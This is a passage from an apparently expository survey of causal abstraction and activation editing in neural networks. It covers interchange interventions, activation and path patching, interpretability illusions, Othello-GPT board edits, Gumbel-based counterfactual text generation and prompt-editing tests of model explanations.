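A more basic problem is that a sufficiently complicated map can make almost any system match almost any high-level model. Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a version of this problem when they argued that simple theories of computation make it trivial for an object to run a program. For example, a rock passes through a series of physical states. If any mapping is allowed, we can pair these in order with the states of a program, and the rock counts as running it. David Chalmers replied that the system's parts must also have the same causal structure as the program, so that the match also holds for what would have happened under other conditions.

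Causal abstraction makes Chalmers's requirement precise, but Sutter and colleagues prove that it doesn't remove the problem if we allow any invertible translation of each layer's activations. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- No two inputs lead to the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, each possible output results from at least one setting of the activations.
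- The network is wide and deep enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm for the task is an abstraction of the network for all interchange interventions. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the usual design for language models, satisfy the second assumption with probability 1 when their weights are random real numbers. They acknowledge that some networks violate the second or third assumption.

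The proof relies on there being far more possible settings of the activations than inputs. We choose new coordinates for a layer so that each coordinate alone identifies the input, and therefore determines the value of every variable in the algorithm. Swapping coordinates between two runs usually creates a combination that no input produces. For each such combination, we work out what the algorithm would output, find an unused setting of the activations that makes the network give that output, and have the map translate the combination into that setting. The map is in effect a lookup table of the algorithm's answers. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting.

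This is a serious problem for using causal abstraction to define counterfactuals. Algorithms with the same outputs can respond differently to interventions, as the upward and downward factorial loops do. If both count as abstractions of one network, then the network doesn't determine what would have happened if an intermediate value had been different, because the answer depends on which algorithm we chose to look for.

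### What the experiments found

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that it can be found. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of increasing complexity on real networks. The simplest maps used individual neurons, the next were linear maps of the kind used in DAS, and the most complex were invertible neural networks.

The first task was matching pairs, with lists of four numbers in place of single bits. The network had three hidden layers of 16 neurons and was right more than 99% of the time. With linear maps, the accuracy for the two-step algorithm fell sharply in the third layer, which would normally suggest that the intermediate values were no longer in that layer. With non-linear maps, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer, and it was above 80% even in untrained networks with random weights.

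The exception was an algorithm that copies the first list of numbers and then computes the answer in a single step. Its accuracy stayed around 50%, no better than guessing, with all three kinds of map. The non-linear map could fit this algorithm with over 99% accuracy on 1,000 training examples, but not on the full set of 1,280,000. Sutter and colleagues think the map was too small to represent the complicated function that the proof describes.

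The second task used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. A text introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and then says that Kristi gave something to someone. The model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. Only the two larger models learned the task, but with non-linear maps the algorithm fitted randomly initialised models of every size with 100% accuracy. These models don't satisfy the theorem's fifth assumption, so the solution must have come from the map.

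The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at around step 3,000. The most complex map had near-perfect accuracy throughout training, so its accuracy could not be used to tell when the model learned the task. The accuracy of linear maps followed the model's performance much more closely, although it was sometimes higher.

In their main experiment, Sutter and colleagues used different sentences for training and testing, but some names appeared in both. When they tested with entirely new names, the non-linear map failed on the random model but remained perfect on the trained one. This is good evidence that the map depended on something in the trained model that wasn't in the random one.

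Sutter and colleagues call the underlying problem the non-linear representation dilemma. We may miss variables that the network stores in other ways if we allow only linear maps, but we learn almost nothing from a good fit if we allow any map. There is no principled way to decide how much complexity to accept.

### Implementation without explanation

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and keep the permissive definition. In their view, a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is an abstraction of it under some translation, even a very complicated one. Such a translation gives us complete control over the network in the algorithm's terms, because it provides a low-level operation for every high-level intervention. If we only want to control one network on one fixed set of inputs, this seems to be all we need.

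Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that a claim that a system implements an algorithm can be true without being a good explanation. We usually want to predict what a system will do with new inputs or after more training. Suppose a child sees two shapes and two faces, and can tell whether both pairs match or both differ. If the child checks whether each pair matches and then compares the results, we would expect them to manage with arrows too, once they can tell up from down. A translation that works like a lookup table supports no such prediction. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore recommend judging a proposed algorithm by how well it predicts unseen cases.

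The experiment with new names supports this approach, but the test inputs have to differ from the training inputs in a relevant way. On the matching task, the maps for random networks scored over 80% on test inputs that weren't in the training data but came from the same distribution. Geiger, Harding and Icard also stress that Sutter and colleagues had difficulty learning the maps at all, though that applies mainly to the algorithm that copies the first list.

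Their reply works better for explanation than for defining counterfactuals. On their account, circuit 2 implements the two-step algorithm, so "if the first pair had not matched" has an exact meaning for that circuit. But on the same account the circuit also implements other algorithms, and their answers to the counterfactual are equally justified. We can use prediction to choose among the algorithms only if they make different predictions about new inputs.

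*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) treats a successful alignment as necessary but not sufficient for showing that a network uses an algorithm. Sun and Toneva compare two networks' internal activations to try to determine whether they share an algorithm, without specifying what it is. They built 600 networks that each used one of six known methods to check whether a list contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Networks with the same method had high similarity scores. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting methods and 0.01 between sorting and counting methods. Such a comparison could show that two networks work alike, but it doesn't define an intervention on either of them.

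### Restricting the maps

The most common restriction is to allow only linear maps, which rules out the lookup table in the proof. This restriction depends on the assumption that networks store information linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly. But small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time, can learn to store the sequence non-linearly, using a vector's direction for the symbol and its size for the position.

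Linear maps can also appear to find a variable that isn't there. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that some linear maps combine causally unrelated features in a way that imitates the target variable. In one task, a map made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Pure rotations are less flexible, and they failed to find meaningful representations in tasks that needed more than a rotation.

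Several other restrictions apply whether or not the map is linear. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) recommends three:

- Assign each low-level variable to at most one high-level variable.
- Penalise maps that ignore real causal influences.
- Intervene on several variables at once, to catch interactions that single changes miss.

The paper acknowledges that these measures make contrived maps less likely but don't rule them out.

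Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, propose a stricter kind of abstraction. The whole model must respond correctly to interventions, and each equation of the high-level model must also correspond to its own piece of the low-level model. In circuit 1, the wires P1 and P2 correspond to the equation for B1, and the comparison of the two sums corresponds to the equation for C. The untranslated circuit 2 has no component that compares B1 and B2. Lorenz and Tull leave open how often ordinary examples of causal abstraction would meet this standard.

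## Editing the activations of neural networks

In one respect, a trained network is the easiest world model to edit, because we know its whole computation graph. Each activation is a fixed function of earlier ones, and the input determines them all. We can therefore treat every activation as a variable in a structural causal model and apply the do-operator to it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. Researchers in this field routinely edit activations in this way, but it is difficult to work out what an edit means.

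### Ways to replace an activation

Let h(x) be the activation of a component, such as a neuron or a whole layer, on input x. The common edits differ in what they replace h(x) with.

| Edit | Replacement for h(x) |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 |
| Mean ablation | the average of h over many inputs |
| Resampling ablation | h(x′), for a random input x′ |
| Activation patching | h(x′), for an input x′ chosen to differ in a particular way |
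| Steering | h(x) + αv, for a direction v and a strength α |

All five hold fixed the network's weights, the input and every activation that doesn't depend on h, and let the activations downstream of h change. Steering also preserves the component of h(x) orthogonal to v.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates activation patching with a simple example. We run a language model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", save a component's activation, and write it into the same component while the model runs on "The Colosseum is in". If the model now continues with "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably helps to recall the location. Activation patching is the low-level half of an interchange intervention.

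A common score for a patch is the share of the original behaviour that it recovers:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted).

Here the clean run is about the Eiffel Tower and the corrupted run is about the Colosseum. Suppose we measure how strongly the model favours "Paris" over "Rome". If the measure is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 after the patch, the recovery is 6/8, or 75%.

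### Three verdicts on one unit

Whether a component seems to matter can depend on the value that replaces its activation. Suppose a network reads a bit x, which is 0 or 1 equally often, stores it in a unit h = 4 + 2x, and outputs |h − 5|. The unit is always 4 or 6, so the output is always 1.

| Edit | Value of h | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 or 6 | 1 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | 5 |
| Mean ablation | 5 | 0 |
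| Resampling ablation | 4 or 6 | 1 |

The unit looks vital under zero ablation, less important under mean ablation, and irrelevant under resampling, because these methods test different things. Resampling shows that the information in h about x makes no difference to the output. Zero ablation shows that the next step relies on h being near 5. Mean ablation sets the unit to its average, a value it never takes in this network, so it isn't a neutral choice.

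### Patching one path and scrubbing an explanation

Path patching (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2023) changes what one component passes to another without changing what the rest of the network receives. Suppose A = x, B = 2A and the output is A + B. With x = 1, the output is 3. We take the value A = 3 from a run with x = 3.

- If we patch A everywhere, the output is 3 + 6 = 9.
- If we patch only the value that B reads, the output is 1 + 6 = 7.
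- If we patch only the value that the output reads directly, the output is 3 + 2 = 5.

The last two edits give A two values at once, which is impossible with do(A=3). To represent them in a structural causal model, we would need a separate variable for each connection. Programmers face the same choice when they decide whether to override one call to a function or all of them.

Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, tests a whole explanation of a network. The explanation specifies which features of the input each part of the network carries. We replace each part's activation with its value on a random input that agrees with the original on those features. If a part is irrelevant according to the explanation, we can use any input. If the explanation is correct, the network should perform as well as before.

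For example, circuit 1 for the matching-pairs task stores a comparison of A1 and A2 in the wires P1 and P2. Suppose we explain these wires as carrying only whether the pair matches. Then for the input 1, 0, 1, 1, we may copy their values from a run on 0, 1, 1, 1. This changes P1 and P2 from 1 and 0 to 0 and 1, and the output stays at 0. Now suppose we explain the wires as carrying only the value of A1. Then for the input 1, 1, 1, 1, we could copy their values from a run on 1, 0, 1, 1, which wrongly changes the output from 1 to 0. If we chose the run to copy from at random, the circuit would be wrong half the time.

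### Activations that no input produces

Edits often create combinations of activations that never occur naturally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* proves that swapping individual coordinates between runs will eventually do this unless the natural activations fill a box aligned with the axes. For example, if they fill a disc of radius 1 centered at the origin, taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc. The paper also reports that three popular methods, including a version of distributed alignment search, cause measurable divergence from natural activations in trained models.

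This is harmless if the difference does not affect the later layers, but misleading if the edit activates a unit that is inactive on all natural inputs, as in a small network from the same paper. Inputs of class A produce the activations (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), and inputs of class B produce (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1). Three units take these activations as input, and the network classifies the input as A if any of them is active. The third unit is active only if h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄ is positive, which is not the case for any natural input.

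To turn B into A, we add the difference between the average activations of the two classes, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The first B state becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which the network classifies as A, but only the third unit is active. If we move the edited state to the nearest mixture of the two natural A states, this unit becomes inactive and the classification returns to B. We therefore learn little from this successful edit about how the network normally recognises class A.

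An edit can also have side effects that appear only in some contexts. After the edit, an extended version of the network outputs class A if a context signal is below 0.75, but a third class, C, if the signal is higher. Without the edit, the network never outputs C when the signal is below 1. To rule out such effects, we would have to test every possible context.

One remedy is to penalise edited activations that are far from the average of natural activations with the intended values. In a synthetic task, training a rotation with this penalty instead of the usual objective cut a measure of divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, while the accuracy of the swaps stayed above 99%. Adding a small penalty also reduced divergence in a 7-billion-parameter language model without making the swaps less accurate. The penalty lowers the risk of activating hidden pathways but doesn't remove it, and there is still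 no general way to tell which divergences are harmful.

### Patches through dormant pathways

Makelov and colleagues show that a patch can have exactly the expected effect while using a pathway that normally does nothing. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x. Its three hidden units have the values (x, 0, x), and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. The first unit has no effect on the output, the second is always 0, and the third passes the input to the output.

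To patch along a direction v of length 1, we replace h with h + (p′ − p)v, where p is the component of h along v and p′ is the same component of the activation we are copying from. Suppose we patch from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1. Patching the third unit gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Patching along the diagonal between the first two units gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This happens because the first unit, which can't affect the output, differs between the two runs, and patching along the diagonal uses that difference to change the second unit, which can affect the output but is the same in every unpatched run.

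Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. As in the task with Juana and Kristi, a text mentions Mary and John, then says that John gave something to someone, so the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier research had shown that GPT-2 Small does this partly by tracking whether the repeated name came first or second, and that the neurons in layer 8 contribute very little. Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in those neurons so that patching it would make the model act as if the names had swapped places. They trained another direction in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction above 100% means that the model preferred the wrong name on average.

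| What the patch replaces | Layer 8 neurons | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| All the activations | −8% | 123.6% |
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The trained direction, minus the part that the relevant later components ignore | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the residual stream, all three patches work. In the neurons, replacing all the activations slightly *increases* the preference for the correct name. The trained direction includes a part that can't influence the output by itself, and removing that part removes most of the direction's effect. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. They also found similar patches that change the facts the model gives, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. This may explain why some methods can edit a fact by changing weights in layers that don't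 seem to store it.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard such patches as discoveries about how networks distribute information. They point out that the third unit in the copying network fails the same test, although it obviously carries the signal: removing the part of its direction that doesn't affect the output lowers the patched output from 5 to 1.8. They also note that the patch in GPT-2's neurons made the model choose the wrong name only 4.2% of the time, and interpret this as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components usually share a signal, so halving the preference through one of them is a large effect.

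Wu and colleagues are right that removing the ignored part isn't a decisive test. But their counterexample doesn't affect the results from replacing the whole layer or randomising its weights. Those results are good evidence that a patch can control a variable from a place where the network doesn't normally use it.

### Back-up components

Editing a component can also leave a network's output unchanged even when that component normally produces all of it. Suppose a main component normally outputs M = 3, a back-up outputs B = max(0, 3 − M), and the network adds the two. B is normally 0, but if we set M to 0, B rises to 3 and the total is still 3. If we also hold B at 0, the total falls to 0.

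Makelov and colleagues mention earlier findings that some components in language models are normally inactive but take over when researchers disable others. In GPT-2, some attention heads copy the correct name to the end of the sentence in the task with Mary and John, and a separate group of back-up heads behaves similarly.

The counterfactual "if M had been 0, the total would still have been 3" is true in the example, but it doesn't imply that M contributed nothing to the actual total. Path patching can test M's contribution separately, because it lets us change what M sends directly to the output without changing what the back-up reads.

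### Statistical guarantees

Researchers usually average the results of an edit over many inputs and report a single number. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats this number as an estimate of an average over two stated distributions, one of inputs and one of interventions. If each test gives a score between 0 and 1, and we fix the number of tests n in advance, then with probability at least 1 − δ the observed average is within

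√(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

of the true one. For a margin of 0.05 at 95% confidence, we need 738 tests.

This guarantee fails if we keep checking the results and stop when they look good. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that remain valid however often we check. In the experiments, a version that exploits low variation between scores needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests than a simpler one.

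One experiment compared a network that recognises handwritten digits with simplified versions that kept up to 256 of the 512 units in one layer. Each test replaced the values of some of the kept units in both networks with values from a second image, then checked whether the networks agreed on the classification. With a 10% chance of replacing each unit, the best simplified network agreed with the original 99.0% of the time, and 64 tests were enough to certify agreement of at least 90%. With a 50% chance, its agreement fell to 68.9%, and none of the simplified networks reached 90%. Calling a simplified model "99% faithful" therefore means little without specifying the distribution of interventions.

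On the task with Mary and John, restoring three attention heads recovered 96.4% of GPT-2's normal behaviour, and restoring thirteen recovered 97.2%. Asiaee's method certified that both groups recovered at least 95%, after 840 tests for the group of three and 357 for the group of thirteen.

Asiaee acknowledges that these guarantees don't show whether an explanation captures the network's causal structure. A patch through a dormant pathway could have a large effect with a very narrow confidence interval.

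### Changing the simulator or changing the world

Editing a network changes the simulator, which isn't necessarily the same as changing the world it represents. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) describe a network that controls a robot vacuum cleaner. A camera takes an image of the living room, and the network turns the image into activations and then motor commands. The network represents the room if a simple function can compute something like the robot's position on a floor plan from the activations.

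If we move the robot, the image changes, and so do the activations and the commands. If we edit the activations so that the function gives a different position, the robot may steer as if it were somewhere else, but the camera image still shows where it really is. If we set a random unit to zero, the commands may correspond to no position at all. Similarly, pulling a chip out of a computer that forecasts the weather might change the forecast, but we couldn't learn from the new forecast what the weather would have been under other conditions.

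To check whether an edit represents a change in the world, we need to know independently what would follow from that change. For board games, we can work this out from the rules. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes Othello as a deterministic process for updating a board, with a constraint on which moves are legal. The rules therefore determine the correct predictions for any altered board.

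### Editing the board in Othello

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT to predict legal moves from 20 million random games. The training data listed the squares played, but not the board states or the rules. The network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. Li and colleagues also trained a version on games that used only three of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate on games with all four openings was still 0.02%, so it can't have simply memorised the games.

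They next trained probes, small classifiers that predict the state of each board square from the network's activations. The best non-linear probe misclassified about 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% when the network was untrained.

To flip a disc, they repeatedly adjusted the activations at the latest move:

h ← h − α ∂L/∂h,

where L measures how far the probe's reading is from the altered board and α sets the size of each step. They left the list of moves unchanged. If N moves were legal on the altered board, they compared these with the network's top N predictions and counted both wrong and missing moves.

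| Altered boards (1,000 of each) | Errors without the edit | Errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable by legal play | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Unreachable by legal play | 2.59 | 0.06 |

The edit therefore changes the predictions in almost the same way that turning over a disc by hand would change the legal moves. The earlier moves stay the same, the rules are broken once, and play continues from the new board. No legal sequence of moves leads to the unreachable boards, so for them the counterfactual requires a small miracle.

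When Li and colleagues flipped the disc on square C4 at only one layer, the next layer changed it back, because it still used unedited activations from earlier moves. The block in the Game of Life similarly repairs a missing corner. Li and colleagues got their best results by editing five layers in turn, which is closer to clamping the disc than to editing it once.

The probe was itself a small network, so it may have computed the board itself, a worry that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely answer it. Linear probes for black and white discs are right only about 75% of the time, but accuracy rises to 99.6% when discs are labelled "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player to move. To flip a disc, they simply added the direction for "mine"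 or "yours" at every layer. This left 0.10 errors per case, compared with 2.72 without an edit. Adding the direction for "empty" to erase a disc left only 0.02, although discs never disappear in Othello.

The board representation doesn't fully explain the network's predictions, however. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes a two-step procedure in which the network first updates the board and then uses it to find legal moves. But Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, the legal moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete board. Board edits still worked in these late positions, with 0.11 errors per case, so Nanda and colleagues suspect that the network uses several circuits. Editing the board representation wouldn't affect any circuit that bypasses it.

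Later research found similar results in networks other than Othello-GPT. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) found that seven language models learned the board layout. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on mixtures of games with different rules, including a game in which trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour. Directions from probes trained on one game worked almost as well for editing the network's representation of the board in another.

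The mixtures also make some counterfactuals ambiguous, because the same list of moves can be legal in two games but lead to different boards. We therefore have to specify the game when we ask what would be legal "if C4 had been white". Chawla and colleagues could control which game's rules the network applied by steering its middle layers. They also warn that editing all the layers at once may change more than intended.

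All three groups that edited boards tested the edits only on the next move. The list of moves does not record the altered disc, so the network may return to the original board as the game continues unless someone repeats the edit.

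## Asking learned simulators what would have happened

Editing activations requires access to a network's internals and some idea of which activations to change. It is easier to change the prompt and see what the network generates. A new prompt is an intervention on the network, since we set the input from outside and the activations change in response. But it usually only adds evidence about the world the text describes, so the network may generate different causes as well as different effects, as in the story with the wet street.

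### Changing a price in a prompt

Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, measured this effect by simulating shoppers with GPT-4o mini. Each prompt gave the model one of 40 grocery products at one of 11 prices, from zero to twice the usual price, and asked whether the customer would buy it. They also surveyed about 1,000 people and found that fewer wanted to buy at higher prices. The simulated shoppers bought more as the price rose, up to a point, and then less.

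Other prompts suggest why. When the model was asked to fill in more details of the scene, a higher price went with a higher price on the last visit, a more expensive competing product and more days until the expiry date. These links are realistic, but they mean that a low price in the prompt doesn't signal a bargain, because the competing product is probably cheap too and the item may be about to expire.

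We could try to hold such details fixed by stating them. Adding each shopper's demographic details improved the results but didn't fully correct them. Stating the competing product's price makes it unusually prominent in the simulated decision, whereas real shoppers often ignore it. Describing the experiment in the prompt helped with every model tested. If the prompt explains that a researcher is varying the price, the price is no longer evidence about anything else in the shop. Conditioning on "a researcher picked this price at random" then has the same effect as intervening on the price, provided the network has learned what random assignment implies.

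### Treating an action as evidence

The same confusion can also arise without anyone editing the prompt, because a text generator's earlier output becomes part of its input. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains the problem with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one. A network learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

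In every record, the opened box contains the prize. If the network chooses, it picks each box with probability 1/2, as the expert did. It then predicts with probability 1 that the box it picked contains the prize. The correct probability is 1/2, because the network, unlike the expert, chose without information about where the prize was.

Let θ be the hidden fact, a the action and o what the action leads to. The two ways of updating on them are

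conditioning: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

intervening: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a).

They differ only in the factor P(a | θ), which captures what an action reveals about the actor's knowledge. We should include it if the expert acted and drop it if the network did.

The factor can even make the network more confident in an action that has just failed. In another example from Ortega and colleagues, one of five slot machines pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert plays the best machine with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose the network plays machine 3 and wins nothing. If it conditions on its own action, it gives the hypothesis that machine 3 is best a weight of 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15, and the same hypothesis about each other machine a weight of 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075. The probability that machine 3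 is best rises from 1/5 to 1/3. If it treats the action as an intervention, it leaves out the expert's probabilities. The weights are then 0.25 and 0.75, and the probability falls to 1/13.

Ortega and colleagues simulated three runs of 20 rounds with each method. In one conditioning run, the network played machine 3 in 19 rounds and won only 5 times, although machine 1 was the best. In another, it settled on machine 2. In all three intervening runs, the network tried several machines and was mostly playing machine 1 by the end.

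For a language model, the hidden fact might be what a human writer knew or intended. If the model writes "cheeseburgers are on the menu", it may continue as if the sentence came from someone who had read the menu. The effect is small when the rest of the text makes the hidden fact clear, and large when the text is ambiguous.

The probabilities of the recorded sequences don't show which update is right. If someone had looked at the choice first and then put the prize in the chosen box, the records would be identical, but choosing a box would determine its contents. As with the copying programs, we need to know which variable came first.

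Ortega and colleagues propose training the network to make the correct update. The network chooses an action and the task continues from there, but the training signal comes from the action an informed expert would have taken. Recorded demonstrations alone are not enough, because they don't show what would have followed a different action.

### Rerunning a text with the same random draws

To ask how a particular text would have continued if an earlier word had been different, we have to reuse the randomness of the original run.

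At each step, a language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score, called a logit. The probability of a token is proportional to e raised to its logit. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, separate the scores from the randomness with the Gumbel-max construction:

next token = the v with the largest value of logit(v) + U(v).

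Each U(v) is an independent draw from the Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of a value below x is exp(−exp(−x)). This rule selects each token with exactly the probability the network assigns it. The network and the noise together form a structural causal model, so we can use Pearl's procedure. We sample noise values that fit the original text, change the network or a token in the prompt, and generate the text again with the same noise.

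Suppose a story set in March continues with sun, rain or snow with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and the model produced "rain". If we change March to January, the probabilities become 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. Relative to rain, the logit for snow rises by ln 2, or about 0.69, and the logit for sun falls by the same amount. Sun's score was already below rain's and has now fallen further behind, so sun can't win. Snow wins only if its score was less than 0.69 below rain's, which has probability 1/5. So the model would still have produced "rain" with probability 4/5.

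We could also sample with the same probabilities by drawing a single number between 0 and 1 and dividing that range into three parts, one for each kind of weather. If the parts are in the order sun, rain, snow, then "rain" in March means the number was between 0.5 and 0.75. In January, every number in that interval gives snow.

| Source of randomness | Continuation in January, given "rain" in March |
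|---|---|
| Gumbel noise for each token, reused | rain 80%, snow 20% |
| One number, reused, in the order sun, rain, snow | snow 100% |
| One number, reused, in the order rain, sun, snow | rain 100% |
| Fresh draws | sun 25%, rain 25%, snow 50% |

The first three methods are different noise couplings, and no test of the model's output probabilities could distinguish them. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that their choice isn't unique, and defend it by its simplicity and its long use in models of how people choose. If we know the sampling routine and random seed, we can work out exactly what the computer would have printed, but that gives us no reason to think that the weather in the story would have followed the same coupling.

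Reusing noise also requires matching the two texts. Ravfogel and colleagues index the noise by position, so if the changed text is one word longer, the noise that helped select "rain" now helps select a different word. The same problem arises when a program reads its random numbers from a single tape.

### Couplings that predictions leave open

The choice of coupling matters outside text generation too. *WorldKernel* (Rovai, 2026) gives an example in which a patient recovers with probability 0.5 without a treatment and 0.7 with it. The share of treated patients who recovered but would not have done so without the treatment depends on the coupling.

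Let c be the probability that a patient would recover with or without treatment. Among treated patients who recover, the share who would not have recovered without treatment is (0.7 − c)/0.7. If the treatment never harms anyone, c is 0.5 and the share is 0.286. If the two outcomes are independent, c is 0.35 and the share is 0.5. The given probabilities only require c to be between 0.2 and 0.5, so the share can be anywhere from 0.286 to 0.714. The causal hierarchy theorem implies that, for almost all causal models, interventional probabilities leave some counterfactual probabilities undetermined.

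Rovai gave Claude the observational and experimental probabilities five times, and it answered 0.40 each time. That value is possible but not justified. Rovai describes it as the answer for independent outcomes, but that would be 0.5. In a test on 300 randomly generated causal models, a language model's answers were off by 0.23 on average, and 28% of them were outside the possible range. A simple method that always assumed independence was off by 0.18 and never gave an impossible answer.

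With more variables, even the direction of an effect can be unknown. In one of Rovai's examples, a treatment works partly through an intermediate variable. Even the combined results of every possible experiment would only show that the direct effect, the part that bypasses this variable, is between −0.381 and +0.187. Rovai concludes that prediction can't represent this kind of uncertainty. A single number can't, but a language model could calculate the range and report it. The width of the range is a limit on what anyone could infer from the data, unlike the impossible answers, which are errors in reasoning.

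Language models can also fail when the answer *is* determined. *Executable Counterfactuals* (Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested them on short programs with a hidden number r. One program returns r − x if x is at most 15. For larger x, it returns x + r if r is below 5, and r × x otherwise. Suppose it returned 2 for x = 3, and we ask what it would have returned for x = 16. The first result implies that r is 5, so the answer is 5 × 16 = 80. 2025 models such as o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet were 25 to 40% less accurate on such questions than when the question stated r, and they mostly failed at inferring r. Reinforcement learning on similar programs made smaller models 1.5 to 2 times as accurate on code and also improved their accuracy on word problems.

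### Holding the meaning fixed instead of the tokens

Reusing the noise for each token can preserve the choice of token but not its meaning. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, describe a text game in which the player meets a bear and can (1) face it, (2) hide or (3) run away. The model picks 2. In the counterfactual, the player meets a lion in the jungle, and option 2 is to face it. The Gumbel noise that made "2" win the first time favours "2" again, so the model switches from a cautious action to a reckless one.

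Pona and colleagues add a variable Y for the meaning of an action in its context, such as whether it is courageous. Their method has three steps:

1. Infer the noise behind Y from the fact that the original action was cautious.
2. Use that noise to find the probable value of Y in the new situation.
3. Choose among the actions with that value according to how likely the model is to take each of them in the new situation.

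Y is an abstraction map, and the third step chooses among the low-level states that share a high-level value, much as imaging does.

In one experiment, Pona and colleagues changed GPT-2 XL's activations to make the subjects of 250 short biographies female, and asked how each biography would then have read. The most probable profession changed in 40% of cases with token noise and in 4% with their method. In a second experiment, they changed the last word of a prompt and tracked the emotion in the continuation. With GPT-2 XL, the emotion changed in 32% of cases with token noise and 2% with their method. With Llama 3.2 1B, it changed in 37% and 5%.

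These results show that the method does what Pona and colleagues designed it to do, but not that its counterfactuals are more accurate. If the model has learned that people expect women to have different jobs, a change of profession may be a real effect of the edit. Treating profession as part of the meaning to preserve assumes that it should not change. The method still needs a noise coupling for Y, and somebody has to choose Y. Its advantage is that this choice is explicit and can match the question, whereas token noise makes the answer depend on details such as how a game numbers its options.

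### Testing explanations by editing prompts

Editing a prompt is much more informative when the question is about the network itself. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, use such edits to test explanations of language models' behaviour. Their system, CHIVE, works in four steps:

1. Sample 30 responses from a model to each of tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations.
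2. Have a second model read the responses and flag unexpected behaviour.
3. Have an investigator model run 5 to 15 experiments, each of which edits the prompt, samples new responses and measures how often the behaviour now occurs.
4. Have a separate model judge how well the experiments support the proposed explanation.

In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain code containing the function randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by "max", rounds down and adds "min". Gemma said randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, but the correct range is 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses. After the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in 1 of 30, so the misleading names caused most of the errors.

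CHIVE draws fresh responses after each edit, so it measures how an intervention changes a rate, not what would have happened to any one response. The difference hardly matters when the effect is this large. If the two rates are exact, at most 1 in 26 of the original errors could have survived the renaming under any noise coupling. But if an edit had reduced a behaviour from 60% to 40%, anywhere from a third to all of the original cases might have disappeared.

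Karvonen and colleagues also used the experiments to test three interpretability tools that describe a network's activations. A predictor model read a conversation and estimated the probability that a given edit would change the behaviour. The correct answer was yes if the edit had changed the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and no if by 15 or less. Some predictors could also consult one of the tools up to five times. None of the tools improved the predictions for either of the two models studied, whether the predictor was Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

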